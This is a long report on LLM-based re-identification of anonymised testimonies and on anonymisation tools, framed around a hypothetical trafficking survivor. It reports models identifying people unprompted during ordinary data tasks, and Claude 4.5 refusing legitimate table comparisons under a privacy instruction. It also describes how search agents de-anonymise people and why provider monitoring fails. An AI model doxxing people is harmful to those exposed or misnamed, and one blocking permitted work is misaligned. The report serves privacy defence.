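Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, identified six scientists from the same group. Both teams withheld the names, so nobody can tell whether these are the six that Li found. One of the scientists had also described their research philosophy in nearly the same words on a public profile, so an editor who removed every fact about the project could still have left a searchable sentence.

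Two later studies covered the whole release. For *AgentDoxx*, Jianing Wen and Li asked a model to name all 1,250 interviewees. Its answers varied between attempts, so they repeated the search up to four times for each person it named. They kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three attempts, with high confidence in at least two. That left 43 matches, only three from the creative professions. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, kept 53, because they also counted interviews the agent had narrowed to a small set of people, such as one paper's co-authors.

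| Study | Interviews attempted | Matches | Share of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 | 25% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | 27% |
| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 | 53 | 4.2% |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | 3.4% |

*Matches in the Anthropic interviews. As a share of all 125 scientists, the first two results are 4.8% and 7.2%.*

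The percentages differ mainly because they are shares of different groups. The 25% is a share of people whose interviews mention something a search engine can find. The 3.4% is a share of a group that also includes the many participants whose ordinary jobs leave little public record. A survivor is closer to the first group if their abuse left a public trace, such as a court case or a newspaper report, and otherwise closer to the second.

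None of these teams had a list of the true names. The 43 matches in the last row are consistent, but a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. The count also leaves out anyone only a stronger model could have found, since Wen and Li used a fairly small one for most of this work.

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested withdrawing the interviews and asking the participants for consent again. According to Li, the company replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. A spokesperson told Northeastern University that the company follows "rigorous de-identification protocols"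 in research where people expect anonymity.

If the redaction was only a courtesy, these attacks are weak evidence of how well a careful anonymisation gate would work, though they do show how much identifying detail a light edit leaves in. The participants may have understood the arrangement differently. Li points out that the interviewer assured people in the general group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", which many would take as a promise of anonymity. Some scientists criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. Anthropic has since interviewed almost 81,000 people with the same tool, so it matters how participants understand such assurances.

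### Matching pseudonymous accounts

Lermen and colleagues tested re-identification on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, usernames and personal links, but kept details such as institutions and interests. An agent with web search then named 226 of the users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

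The agent's success depended on what people had written about. It identified 13 of 25 Reddit users who posted in academic forums, but only 9 of 36 who had asked for advice on software careers. Lermen and colleagues think the software users were harder to identify because many of them discussed general technical topics without mentioning an employer or a project.

In other experiments, the program had to find the right person in a fixed list. An intruder who accepts only the program's most confident answers makes fewer mistakes but also identifies fewer people. The researchers therefore set a precision, such as 99 correct names out of every 100 given, and measured recall at that precision. Recall here means the share of people correctly matched, not the share of identifiers that a reviewer finds in a text.

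| Task | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to one of 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 54% | 45% |
| Match film fans across Reddit communities, all users | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, users with one film in common between their two profiles | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| The same, users with ten or more films in common | 48% | 17% |

*Results of the strongest method in each experiment by Lermen and colleagues.*

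An older method, adapted from a 2008 attack on Netflix ratings, had a recall of only 0.1% on the LinkedIn task. The new method's recall at 90% precision fell fairly slowly as the list of candidates grew, from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000, and the researchers estimate about 45% for a million.

Small details can quickly add up to identify someone. Ko and colleagues asked GPT-5 to pick a person out of 1,000 Netflix users from a few film ratings, with errors added to the scores and dates. It found the right user 79% of the time from ratings of two films and 99% from eight.

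In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's history into two parts separated by a year, then tried to match the parts. They matched about a third of 5,000 users at 99% precision. The task is like linking an abandoned account to a new one, so a survivor who changes accounts to get away from someone may still be easy to connect to her old account if she keeps the same city, job and hobbies.

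These tests probably overstate how many people an intruder would find in practice. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn is not trying to hide, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect precision to fall less than recall when an intruder targets more careful people.

### A test with known answers

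Wen and Li wanted to test agents on interviews for which they knew each subject's identity. They chose 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on a Reddit forum and had linked to web pages about their lives or work. A model used facts from those pages to write an artificial interview with each person about using AI at work, and reviewers then removed direct identifiers. When 30 people tried to tell a sample of these interviews from real Anthropic ones, they were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

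The researchers told each agent to name the interviewee and allowed it up to ten searches. They blocked results from the forum where they had found the interviewees. Of the 15 combinations of model and settings, the five strongest named the right person in 47.0–48.3% of the interviews and took between 41 seconds and about four minutes per interview on average. One setting of GPT-5.6 Terra took only 13 seconds and named the right person in 38.9%.

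Two of the five strongest systems ran on open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run. A company that offers a model online can monitor its use and block some requests, but it can't do so for a copy on someone else's computer. Lermen and colleagues doubt that monitoring would work well even online, because the steps in re-identification resemble ordinary summarising and searching.

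Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, identified 15–28% of the interviewees without searching the web, from what they had learned in training. An older model, GPT-4.1 Mini, identified 2.8%.

Kimi K3 often used search to check a guess. In 22% of all the interviews, it searched for the right name before any result had shown it, then answered correctly. In another 19%, it first found the name in the search results. When the test was repeated without search, the model still identified 81% of the first group but only 25% of the second. If the model identified Ilse at all, it would probably be by finding her name through search, since it is unlikely to have learned anything about her.

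The hardest part for the agents was finding the right page. When a search result included the person's name, they identified that person 91% of the time, but even the most successful agent found the name for only 53% of the interviews. The main protection for someone like Ilse is that no page names her, or that nothing in her testimony leads to one, because an agent that reaches such a page will probably recognise the match.

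Fame helped the agents less than one might expect. Counting only confident answers, they identified 51% of professors on average and 6% of actors. Wen and Li suggest this is because a professor's institution, subject and publications are all on public record and together point to one person, while a film credit is shared with a large cast. The actors' interviews also contained a smaller share of the facts from their web pages, which may explain some of the difference. A well-known person can be hard to identify from a text that mentions little of what she is known for, and an obscure person can be easy to identify if a public page repeats the facts in her account.

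The agents' confidence ratings often indicated which names were correct. The agents sometimes suggested several people for one interview, so only 18–45% of all the names from the six strongest combinations with search were correct. Among the names that these agents rated with high or very high confidence, 89–97% were correct. Without search, Kimi K3 gave confident answers for about 12% of the interviews instead of 39%, but those answers were about as reliable as the ones it gave with search.

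Some models' confidence ratings were unreliable. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 97% of the names rated "very high" were correct, but only 44% of those rated "high" were. Without search, only about 55% of the names DeepSeek-V4 Flash rated "very high" were correct, compared with 99% when it had search. An intruder unaware of this could confidently identify the wrong person.

### When the name is wrong

When a model gives a wrong answer, it usually names a real person. In the *AgentDoxx* tests, agents sometimes had the right name in their search results but gave a different answer. In 81.6% of those cases, the agent named another specific person.

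If that happened with Ilse's testimony, people might believe that another woman had been a victim of forced labour, and the foreman could turn up at her door. A testimony also describes the people who did harm, so an agent that picks the wrong cannery may lead readers to accuse an innocent man of taking workers' passports.

The person wrongly named would find it hard to clear her name, because the evidence that someone else is the speaker is confidential. The charity could say publicly that she is not the speaker, but each denial removes one candidate, and any later refusal to comment would look like confirmation. False matches do not protect the real speaker either. Wen and Li point out that a defence which sends intruders to an unrelated person only moves the harm to that person.

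Wrong names are likely to be more common among survivors than in these tests, because every person in the *AgentDoxx* collection had a public page to find. Suppose an agent correctly names half of the speakers who have a matching public record and wrongly names 2% of those who have none. In a collection of 100 testimonies, if 50 speakers have a record, the agent would give about 25 correct names and one wrong one. If only five have a record, it would give two or three correct names and about two wrong ones. The share of names that are wrong would rise from about 4% to 43%, even though the agent's error rate for speakers without a record stays at 2%.

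The real Anthropic interviews suggest a similar problem. In Wen and Li's first search, the agent confidently named 61 interviewees, and a second search of some of the other interviews added 11. Only 42 of these 72 names passed the repeated checks. The other 30 failed because the agent did not name the same person consistently enough, though they may still have been correct. An intruder who ran only the first search would have seen 61 names with no sign of which were doubtful.

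Lermen and colleagues are more optimistic about the precision an intruder could achieve. They estimate that a program could find about 9% of the people who have a match at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 has one. That would require the program to wrongly name no more than about one in a million of the people without a match. The test included only 5,000 such people, far too few to measure so low an error rate.

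### How far the results apply to survivors

Almost everyone in these studies had a professional life that was visible online, and the interviews asked about it. Wen and Li warn that their results do not estimate the risk to the general population. Survivors often have less on the public record, and some have worked hard to keep it that way. A search agent has much less to match when someone talks about what happened at home and no court or newspaper ever mentioned their abuser.

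Other records can serve the same purpose as the scientists' publications. If the foreman stood trial, the judgment may describe the biscuit tin and the walk to the police station. A newspaper may have reported the case without naming Ilse, but if it named the foreman, an intruder could look for people connected with him. Old posts can also help identify her, such as a comment she made years ago about the flood, or a relative's birthday message to her daughter.

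Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, show how much difference a matching record can make to re-identification. They asked a small language model to fill in the masked details in 127 human rights judgments from the collection that the Oslo law students had annotated. In one test, the model had access to general background, including court summaries, legal reports and artificial articles about the cases. In the other, it also had access to the original judgments.

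| Detail to recover | General background | Original judgments available |
|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiers | 7% | 82% |
| Contextual details | 16% | 55% |
| All masked details | 15% | 57% |

*Share recovered exactly by the most successful method overall in the study by Charpentier and Lison.*

The model rarely recovered a name from general background alone, but it recovered most names when it had the original text. A survivor's published testimony seldom has an exact original online, but someone who gave evidence to a court or public inquiry may have told the same story there in similar words. The figures in the first column may also be too low for current systems, because the model was small and could not search the live web.

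Deußer and colleagues describe an earlier study, from 2024, that found a low risk of language models identifying people in well-anonymised Swiss court decisions, with the caveat that the threat could grow. The study predates the search agents in *AgentDoxx*. It still suggests that careful editing made identification harder for the models of the time, whereas the Anthropic interviews were only lightly redacted.

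People with no public role can also be identifiable. In 2006 the internet company AOL released its users' search histories with the names removed. Ko and colleagues selected 40 long histories with recurring places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests, excluding any in which users had searched for their own names. A search agent proposed identities that the team could confirm for ten of the users. In one case, searches about a specialised profession, local institutions and particular venues together matched one person in public records.

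The team chose the 40 histories from about 1.6 million because they looked promising, so identifying ten of them does not give a general success rate. But an agent could identify some people about 20 years later from searches they had typed with no thought of publication. Their histories could include searches about illness, debt or family crises, which identification would link to a name. A long life story is more like such a history than like an interview about work.

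The same team gave an agent 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from a research group of at most 12 people. The agent correctly named one member by combining hints about location, research topic and career dates from several conversations. For most of the other conversations, it could only narrow the search to a broad set of people. That may be the more typical outcome for a survivor with little public record, although someone who knew her may be able to identify her from the same details.

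An acquaintance who recognises someone's story can also use an agent to find out where that person lives. The foreman would recognise Ilse's story immediately, but he may not know where she lives now. He would learn from the testimony that she cuts hair and has a ten-year-old daughter, and he could ask an agent to find her using her name and those two facts.

Agents are already good at building a file on a named person. In December 2026, researchers from ETH Zurich and other organisations published *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, which the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 described in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026). An agent compiled files on about 140 volunteers. The files cost about $100 each and averaged 12,800 words. The 89 volunteers who read their whole file rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27% thought it contained something that could seriously harm them or people close to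 them. One man's file revealed an affair he thought he had hidden well, because the agent had worked out that two of his relationships overlapped.

The volunteers may have been less guarded online than someone hiding from a violent man. Even so, such an agent could make it more dangerous for a testimony to mention the speaker's present life. An editor who considers only whether strangers could identify Ilse might keep the references to hairdressing and the daughter, because thousands of women fit both details.

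### Identification as a by-product of other tasks

In all the attacks so far, someone wanted to identify a person. Ko and colleagues also tested whether a model would identify someone during an ordinary task. They wrote 60 pairs of artificial tables with ten rows each. In each pair, one table was anonymous, the other had customer numbers or similar labels, and exactly one person appeared in both. In one example, the user asked whether customers who write product reviews also spend more money. Answering required both tables, but the model did not need to match customers to the anonymous reviews.

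| Model | Harmless task | Asked to find anyone who appears in both tables |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 77% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 85% |

*How often each model identified the person who appeared in both tables, in the study by Ko and colleagues.*

Claude 4.5 usually made the connection without being asked, while GPT-5 rarely did so until the user asked. The tables were tiny and always contained a match, so the figures do not measure how often this would happen with real testimonies. All three models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

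The same thing could plausibly happen inside a charity. A member of staff might ask a model with web search to check the dates in Ilse's testimony against news reports, or to write a short note on the flood for readers. The model may find an article that names her and include it in the note. The charity would then have a document linking her name to her story, and the search terms may already have disclosed parts of the testimony to an outside company.

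In the tests with tables, an instruction to protect privacy sharply cut the rate of identification during harmless tasks, to 7% for Claude 4.5, 5% for o4-mini and zero for GPT-5. The models also did their tasks slightly less well, with GPT-5's average score falling from 0.87 to 0.77. When the user asked Claude 4.5 to find one particular person, its score fell much further, from 0.99 to 0.45, because it also refused legitimate comparisons between the tables.

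## How well anonymising software and language models remove identity

A charity can tell its own models to protect privacy, but it can't control the models other people run on a published testimony, so the protection has to come from changes to the text. The automatic part of an anonymisation gate can mask details, make them vaguer, rewrite whole passages or replace true details with false ones. The versions below show what each method might do to one sentence from Ilse's account.

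| Method | Possible result |
|---|---|
| None | In March 2014, the week of the flood, I walked out in his wife's boots, nine miles to the police station. |
| Entity masking | In [date], the week of the flood, I walked out in his wife's boots, [distance] to the police station. |
| Generalising | In the mid-2010s, during bad weather, I walked out in borrowed shoes, several miles to get help. |
| Rewriting against a simulated attacker | One day I left on foot and found help. |
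| False details | In October 2011, the week of the rail strike, I walked out in his brother's coat, six miles to the hospital. |

### Names that masking software misses

Masking software can find most of the names in a collection of texts and still leave part of a name in many of the texts. Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024), in *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, trained a small language model to find names in reports of suspected side effects sent to the UK's Yellow Card scheme. The model found 155 of the 179 first names, surnames and sets of initials in the test reports, a recall of 87%. Only 71 of the 5,042 reports contained a name, and 13 of those 71 (18%) still contained part of one after masking.

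Most of these leaks were minor. An expert who reviewed them judged that one report still had a full name, which is a direct identifier, and that two others had a name that could identify someone in combination with the rest of the text. The other ten had only fragments, such as initials or a lone first name. In three of the 13 reports, the missed text may not have been a name at all, as with "Person A". The expert's judgement probably holds better for readers who don't know the patient than for an acquaintance, who might recognise the patient from initials and an unusual illness.

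The full name that the software missed was of Indian origin. The software caught the same name when the team put it into a different report, and it caught other Indian names in the original report. The failure apparently depended on the combination of that name and its context, which makes such errors hard to predict. The test set contained too few names to show whether the software misses some kinds of names more often than others.

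Training on similar text made a large difference. A version trained only on hospital records detected 21% of the shortest names and initials, while a version also trained on Yellow Card reports detected 75%. A charity that buys a tool developed for hospitals should therefore test it on its own testimonies first. Meldau and colleagues consider their software good enough for sharing reports with trusted organisations that monitor drug safety, which is a much easier standard to meet than the one for publication.

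*De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* (Lukmanjaya, Cox and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to survivors' accounts. The researchers worked with reports of suspected child abuse and neglect in South Australia, on an offline laptop in the child protection department's office. Their software takes the names of relatives and alleged abusers from the form at the start of each report, then searches the narrative for variants of those names. It finds schools and hospitals by comparing the text with official lists.

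| Type of identifier | Mentions in 100 reports | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 466 | 1.00 |
| Date | 2,684 | 1.00 |
| Address | 1,001 | 0.99 |
| Reference number | 572 | 0.96 |
| Time | 541 | 0.94 |
| Name | 7,464 | 0.92 |
| School | 113 | 0.92 |
| Hospital | 52 | 0.62 |
| Early learning centre | 17 | 0.61 |

*Results from the evaluation by Lukmanjaya and colleagues. Recall is rounded to two decimal places.*

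Each report contained about 75 mentions of names, so a recall of 0.92 means the software missed an average of six per report. In 32 of the 100 reports, it missed a name that was not on the form. It missed misspelled names in 16 reports and nicknames in 11. It also often missed hospital names because staff had abbreviated them.

Lukmanjaya and colleagues argue that a surviving nickname often adds little practical risk, because "Johnny" could be anyone. That is true for a stranger, but a relative might recognise the child. The software is also not designed to remove rare events, so the researchers rely on restricted access to the reports to limit that risk. They say people still need to check the output.

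Language models do not necessarily have higher recall. The better of the two local models that Adeseye and colleagues tested on interview transcripts found just over 91% of the sensitive data. If its errors were independent, it would find all 20 identifiers in a text only about 15% of the time.

### Scoring tools by the risk that remains

Recall weights every missed detail equally, so Krčo and colleagues designed RAT-Bench, published in February 2026, to measure how easily someone could identify a person from the details each tool left in the text.

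The researchers took attributes such as date of birth, state and occupation from US census survey records, and added invented direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers. A model wrote text depicting a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting, using five of a person's attributes and one direct identifier. The researchers included only people whom those five attributes would identify with a probability above 90%. Some texts stated the details in standard form, some used slang or unusual formats, and some only implied them.

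After each tool had processed the texts, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to try to infer the missing details. If it recovered a direct identifier, they counted the person as re-identified. Otherwise, they used the method of Rocher and colleagues to calculate the chance that its correct guesses would pick out the right person from the US population. They counted the person as re-identified if this chance was above 20%, which is equivalent to the common threshold of k = 5.

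| Tool | Standard form | Unusual form | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Scrubadub | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| GliNER | 67% | 71% | 28% |
| UniNER | 41% | 81% | 37% |
| Textwash | 39% | 55% | 32% |
| TEM | about 91% | 85% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1, Anthropic prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic prompt | 48% | 64% | 33% |
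| Llama 3.1 8B, Anthropic prompt | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, Rescriber prompt | 45% | 76% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Rescriber prompt | 36% | 63% | 25% |

*Share of people re-identified in RAT-Bench. Azure and Presidio are Microsoft tools. TEM replaces words at random under a form of differential privacy. The Anthropic and Rescriber prompts are instructions for removing personal information.*

Azure had the lowest rate for stated details, partly because it often removed harmless words too. GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt came close on standard details and kept more of the text. The tools barely helped when details were only implied. Their average rate was 28%, compared with 32% for untouched text.

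The tools usually caught names and numbers written in standard form, so most of the remaining risk in those texts came from contextual details. The risk grew with the number of details, and the re-identification rate for Presidio reached 60% in texts with nine contextual details and no direct identifiers. Language also affected Presidio, whose re-identification rate for standard details was 48% in a set of English texts but 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. GPT-4.1 did about equally well in all three languages. A charity that collects testimonies in several languages may therefore protect some speakers much less than others.

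A low score would still not show that Ilse was safe. The calculation covers only attributes in the census data, so the boots and the biscuit tin would not raise her score. The attacker also had no web search, and stronger models have since appeared.

A tool can also mask nearly every identifying expression and still leave most of the information recoverable. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, examined this in 144 human rights judgments from the collection that the Oslo law students annotated. For each person in a judgment, they recorded facts such as name, sex, age, nationality and occupation, then counted how many a model could still infer after anonymisation.

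A masking program built for these judgments covered 94% of the identifying words, including nearly all direct identifiers, but protected only 33% of the facts. GPT-4.1, instructed to redact personal details, protected 67%. The measure of protected facts gives someone's sex the same weight as their name, so it doesn't show what share of people could be identified. It does show how much ordinary wording reveals. If software masked "cannery" in Ilse's account, a reader could still tell what work she did from "gut herring".

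### Vaguer details and simulated attackers

Generalising replaces a detail with a less specific one that is still true. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) describes a method in which a language model lists several replacements, from fairly precise to very vague. The software then tests whether a model can guess the original detail from a replacement and the surrounding text, and uses the results to choose a replacement.

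For "gut herring at the cannery", the list might run from "clean fish in a factory" through "work in food processing" to "do manual work". A model that was also given Ilse's line about brine might infer fish from "food processing", so the software would have to use a vaguer phrase or change that line too. On human rights judgments, this method balanced privacy and usefulness better than the other methods in the comparison.

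Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers*, go further and let a simulated attacker guide the whole rewrite. The attacker is a model that tries to infer personal attributes from the text and explains which clues it used. A second model rewrites the passages containing those clues, and the attacker tries again on the new version. The two models repeat this until the attacker can infer nothing more or they reach a fixed number of rounds. In Ilse's case, the attacker might first infer a coastal town from the herring. After the second model removed the herring, the attacker might infer from the passport that she had come from abroad.

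The team tested the method on comments from 426 Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 as the final attacker. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original comments and 66.3% after masking by Azure. The figure was 45.3% after three rounds of rewriting and 41.6% after five. Five rounds of GPT-4 rewriting without the attacker's feedback protected people less than two rounds with it.

The overall figures combine very different kinds of personal information. After three rounds of rewriting, the attacker still named the right country 46.1% of the time, but the right city only 1.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% after Azure's masking. Since a city narrows the search far more than a country, the overall figures may understate how much the rewriting reduced the risk of identification. Some correct inferences were also guesses based on stereotypes, such as assuming that someone who writes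 about lipstick is a woman.

But the attacker needs a complete list of what to look for. Krčo and colleagues tested the same method on their own texts, which could contain 15 types of detail. With all 15 listed, the method cut the re-identification rate for standard details to 2%. With only five listed, the rate was 44%, and with Presidio's general-purpose list it was 56%. Most of the method's advantage disappeared when the list was incomplete, as it would be for a life story.

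Rewriting aimed at protecting one person can also leave others in the text less protected. Oh and colleagues used the method to protect the applicants in human rights judgments. With five of the six models tested, facts about the applicants were better protected than facts about everyone in the judgment taken together. The largest gap was 47% against 36%. A program set to protect Ilse might do little to protect her daughter or the other women at the cannery.

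The pattern reversed in short online posts, where hiding the author's details often hid their family's too. For example, changing "married life with Lisa" to "life with others" protects both spouses. Longer accounts that describe several people separately probably need a check for each person.

### Defences against web search

None of those attackers could search the web. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li tested several defences against 12 combinations of model and settings, nearly all with web search. They used 143 of their artificial interviews containing real people's details. For each interview, at least one attacker had already identified the subject, so the rates below are higher than they would be for the whole collection.

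| Treatment | Characters changed | Average success rate | Success rate of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Entity masking | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Paraphrasing passages chosen from attacks | 0.91% | 48.4% | 71.3% |
| Entity masking and paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Redacting passages chosen from attacks | 2.64% | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| False details | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

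*Share of 143 interviews in which attackers named the right person.*

The averages include weak attackers, such as an old model without search that identified only 11.2% of people even from untouched interviews. A determined intruder would use a strong model or try several. After entity masking, 85.3% of the interviewees were still identified by at least one attacker. With false details, the figure was 69% (99 of 143).

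Masking did so little because most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases. A job description, a project and a period of time can together identify one person, even if none of them is a named entity. Paraphrasing helped more but usually kept the same facts, so an agent could still search for them.

For two of the treatments, Wen and Li used earlier attacks to find identifying passages. A model read the attackers' search queries, findings and some of their reasoning, then marked the wording that had helped them. Wen and Li trained a small open-weight model on these examples to mark similar wording in new interviews. It found 52% of what the larger model had marked, and redacting the wording it marked cut the attacks' average success rate nearly as much as adding false details did. A charity could run such a model on its own computer, but this one was trained on interviews about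 work and might not recognise identifying wording in an account of abuse.

Wen and Li also tried leaving the text unchanged and instructing the attacking models to protect privacy. The average success rate fell to 21.6%, lower than with any change to the text. This offers no protection against an intruder, who can leave the instruction out. It could give some protection when a charity uses search agents for its own work. However, among the answers that withheld the name, 37% came from agents that had already found it during their search, and 58% still described the person in detail. The charity's search logs could therefore contain a name that the agent left out of its answer.

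In a study published in May 2026, Li and colleagues added web search to the anonymising process. Their system, AURA, starts with a standard list of eight personal attributes. A model with web search then reads the interview and adds any other details that could identify this speaker. This partly solves the problem of incomplete lists, because a search could show, for example, that someone could identify a town from the flood.

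AURA next rewrites the interview repeatedly to find the passages that reveal the listed details. It masks those passages in the original, leaving the rest unchanged, and generates several possible replacements. Among the versions that are not too specific, it chooses the one that leaks least. If versions tie, it picks the one that loses the least content.

The team compared AURA with other methods on their 53 matches from the real Anthropic interviews. Three models with web search then tried to identify the speakers again. To measure how much useful information remained, the team paired facts about each speaker's background with points the speaker had made, and had another model judge how much of each pair a reader could still recover.

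| Method | Interviews identified, of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Simulated attacker, method of Staab and colleagues | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with details added by web search | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 140 per word | 4–10 | 59.3% |
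| Differential privacy, ε = 10 per word | 0 | 0.0% |

*Results from Li and colleagues. Ranges for identification cover the three attackers, and AURA's also cover three versions of the program.*

AURA protected identities better than any other method that left the interviews usable, and it kept more information than the earlier method with a simulated attacker. Much of the privacy gain seems to come from the web search at the start. Versions of AURA that skipped the search and used only the eight standard attributes left between 3 and 14 interviews identifiable.

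A single rewrite with detailed instructions left about twice as many people identifiable as one with brief instructions. The detailed instructions specified what to preserve as well as what to change, so the model may have kept details that identified the speaker. A charity therefore cannot assume that a more detailed prompt will produce a safer text.

Even AURA's best results leave some doubt. Seven of 53 is 13%, which would be many people in a collection of survivors' testimonies. For two versions, one attacker identified nobody, but with only 53 interviews the true rate could still be about 5%. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest average success rate of the attackers, and newer models may identify more people. Li and colleagues say AURA offers no formal guarantee and advise testing each release against several attackers.

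### What the text loses

The methods that protected people best also removed or changed the most information. AURA's rewrites of the interviews mainly lost details of the speakers' backgrounds. The versions with web search kept 96–98% of the points people made, regardless of who made them. That may be enough for research on how scientists use AI. But in Ilse's testimony, it matters that she was nineteen and that her employer held her passport, and a summary of her opinions about the work would leave out most of what happened to her.

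Automatic measures can also miss changes that a person would notice. In a separate check by Li and colleagues, human readers judged 86.9% of 122 rewrites faithful to the original. About one in eight were judged unfaithful, which is a high rate if someone may later rely on the exact facts.

Readers tend to prefer a fluent rewrite to a text full of blanks. Staab and colleagues asked 50 people to rate anonymised online comments on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4's rewrites averaged 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preservation of meaning, while Azure's masked versions averaged 0.38 and 0.47. But the rewrites' score for meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three, so extra rounds can remove meaning even when the text still reads well.

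Small models that run locally can damage a text more. In *Look Twice before You Leap* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a version of the simulated-attacker method running on Llama 3 8B reduced expressive posts to vague summaries. A larger model rated them 3.5 out of 10 for preserving the original meaning. The small model often flagged harmless phrases as revealing and deleted them.

Duan and colleagues added a step in which the same model checks each supposed leak before any editing. The meaning score rose to 7.1, while the share of attributes an attacker could infer rose only from 19% to 21%, compared with 44% for the original posts. People who reviewed a sample of the check's decisions found that it had wrongly dismissed about 5% of genuine leaks with Llama and 14% with Qwen2.5 7B, another small model. A charity that avoids outside servers therefore has to watch for both over-editing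 and missed clues.

Masking can also remove the relationships a reader needs to understand an account. Lukmanjaya and colleagues give an invented example in which a man comes home drunk and hits someone in the face. If every name becomes "[PERSON]", a reader can't tell whether he hit the child or the child's mother. Their software replaces names with "[FATHER]", "[MOTHER]" or "[CHILD]" instead, so a reader can still tell domestic violence from child abuse.

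With this approach, a wrong label can change who did what. The software mishandled unusual names in 11 of the 100 test reports. A child called "John John", for example, could become "[FATHER] [FATHER]". Readers may take a wrong label as fact, whereas a blank would have shown that something was missing.

### False details in testimony used as evidence

Software can use false details in two ways. The milder way is to replace only names and similar identifiers with realistic substitutes. If the software misses a real name, a stranger may not be able to tell it from the invented ones. Meldau and colleagues considered this for side-effect reports but thought the substitutes would worry readers and be hard to explain to everyone who received a report. Substitutes would also do little to hide Ilse from the foreman, who knows her real name.

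The stronger form also changes facts. Duan and colleagues tested one such method, IncogniText, which is designed to mislead an attacker about the author. It cut the share of attributes the attacker could infer to 12%, the lowest of the local methods on that set of posts. But about 65% of the rewritten posts contained information with no basis in the original.

Search agents can sometimes identify a person despite false details. In *AgentDoxx*, some interviews contradicted what the agents had found about a person, but the agents attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and still named the right person. Other interviews remained identifiable because the software had changed a fact in one place and left a clue to it elsewhere. For example, if the software changed the year of Ilse's escape to 2011 but kept the flood, an agent could still find the town.

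False details are especially harmful when someone uses a testimony as evidence. If the published version has Ilse walking to a hospital in October 2011, it contradicts the police log from March 2014. A lawyer for the foreman could use the difference to attack her credibility, even though the charity's software introduced it. A researcher counting forced labour cases by year would put hers in the wrong year, and a reader who learned that some facts were invented would not know which to believe.

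Masking and truthful generalisation avoid this problem. "In the mid-2010s" is less useful than "March 2014", but it doesn't contradict the police record. Staab and colleagues accept that masking suits legal documents and patient records, where it matters that the rest of the text is unchanged and fluent prose is less important.

An invented detail can also shift suspicion to another real person. The charity might not notice this if it checks only that the new version no longer points to Ilse.

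## Whether people and models do better together

Most anonymisation processes end with a person checking the software's output, which many people find reassuring. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* describes a UK citizens' jury that considered how to remove identifiers from medical notes. All 18 jurors were at least somewhat comfortable with a person and a computer doing this together, 17 with a computer alone and 16 with a person alone.

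How much a reviewer adds depends on how many of the software's misses they catch. Suppose software finds 92% of the identifiers in a text, as it did for names in the South Australian child protection reports. If a reviewer then finds 81% of the rest, which was the average recall of a single clinician on unmarked nursing notes, the combined recall is 98.5%. If errors are independent, the chance of finding every identifier in a text with 20 of them is then about 74%. If the reviewer finds only 30% of the rest, that chance falls to 32%.

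A reviewer may well be worse at finding the identifying details a model has missed than at finding those in an unprocessed text, because people and models can overlook the same details and people may read less carefully once a model has checked the text.

### Errors that a person can catch

People are good at recognising identifiers in unexpected forms. In *Development of an Open-Source Annotated Glaucoma Medication Dataset From Clinical Notes*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022) used software called Philter to replace likely identifiers with asterisks in notes about 480 glaucoma patients. Two ophthalmologists then read all the notes, in several rounds, and found ten identifiers that the software had missed: seven names of private clinics, one address and two mistyped dates, one of which had two slashes in a row and no day.

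Ten identifiers in 480 notes is a low rate, but it includes only those the two doctors found. Nobody planted test identifiers or had another reader check the notes, so the share of identifiers the doctors missed is unknown.

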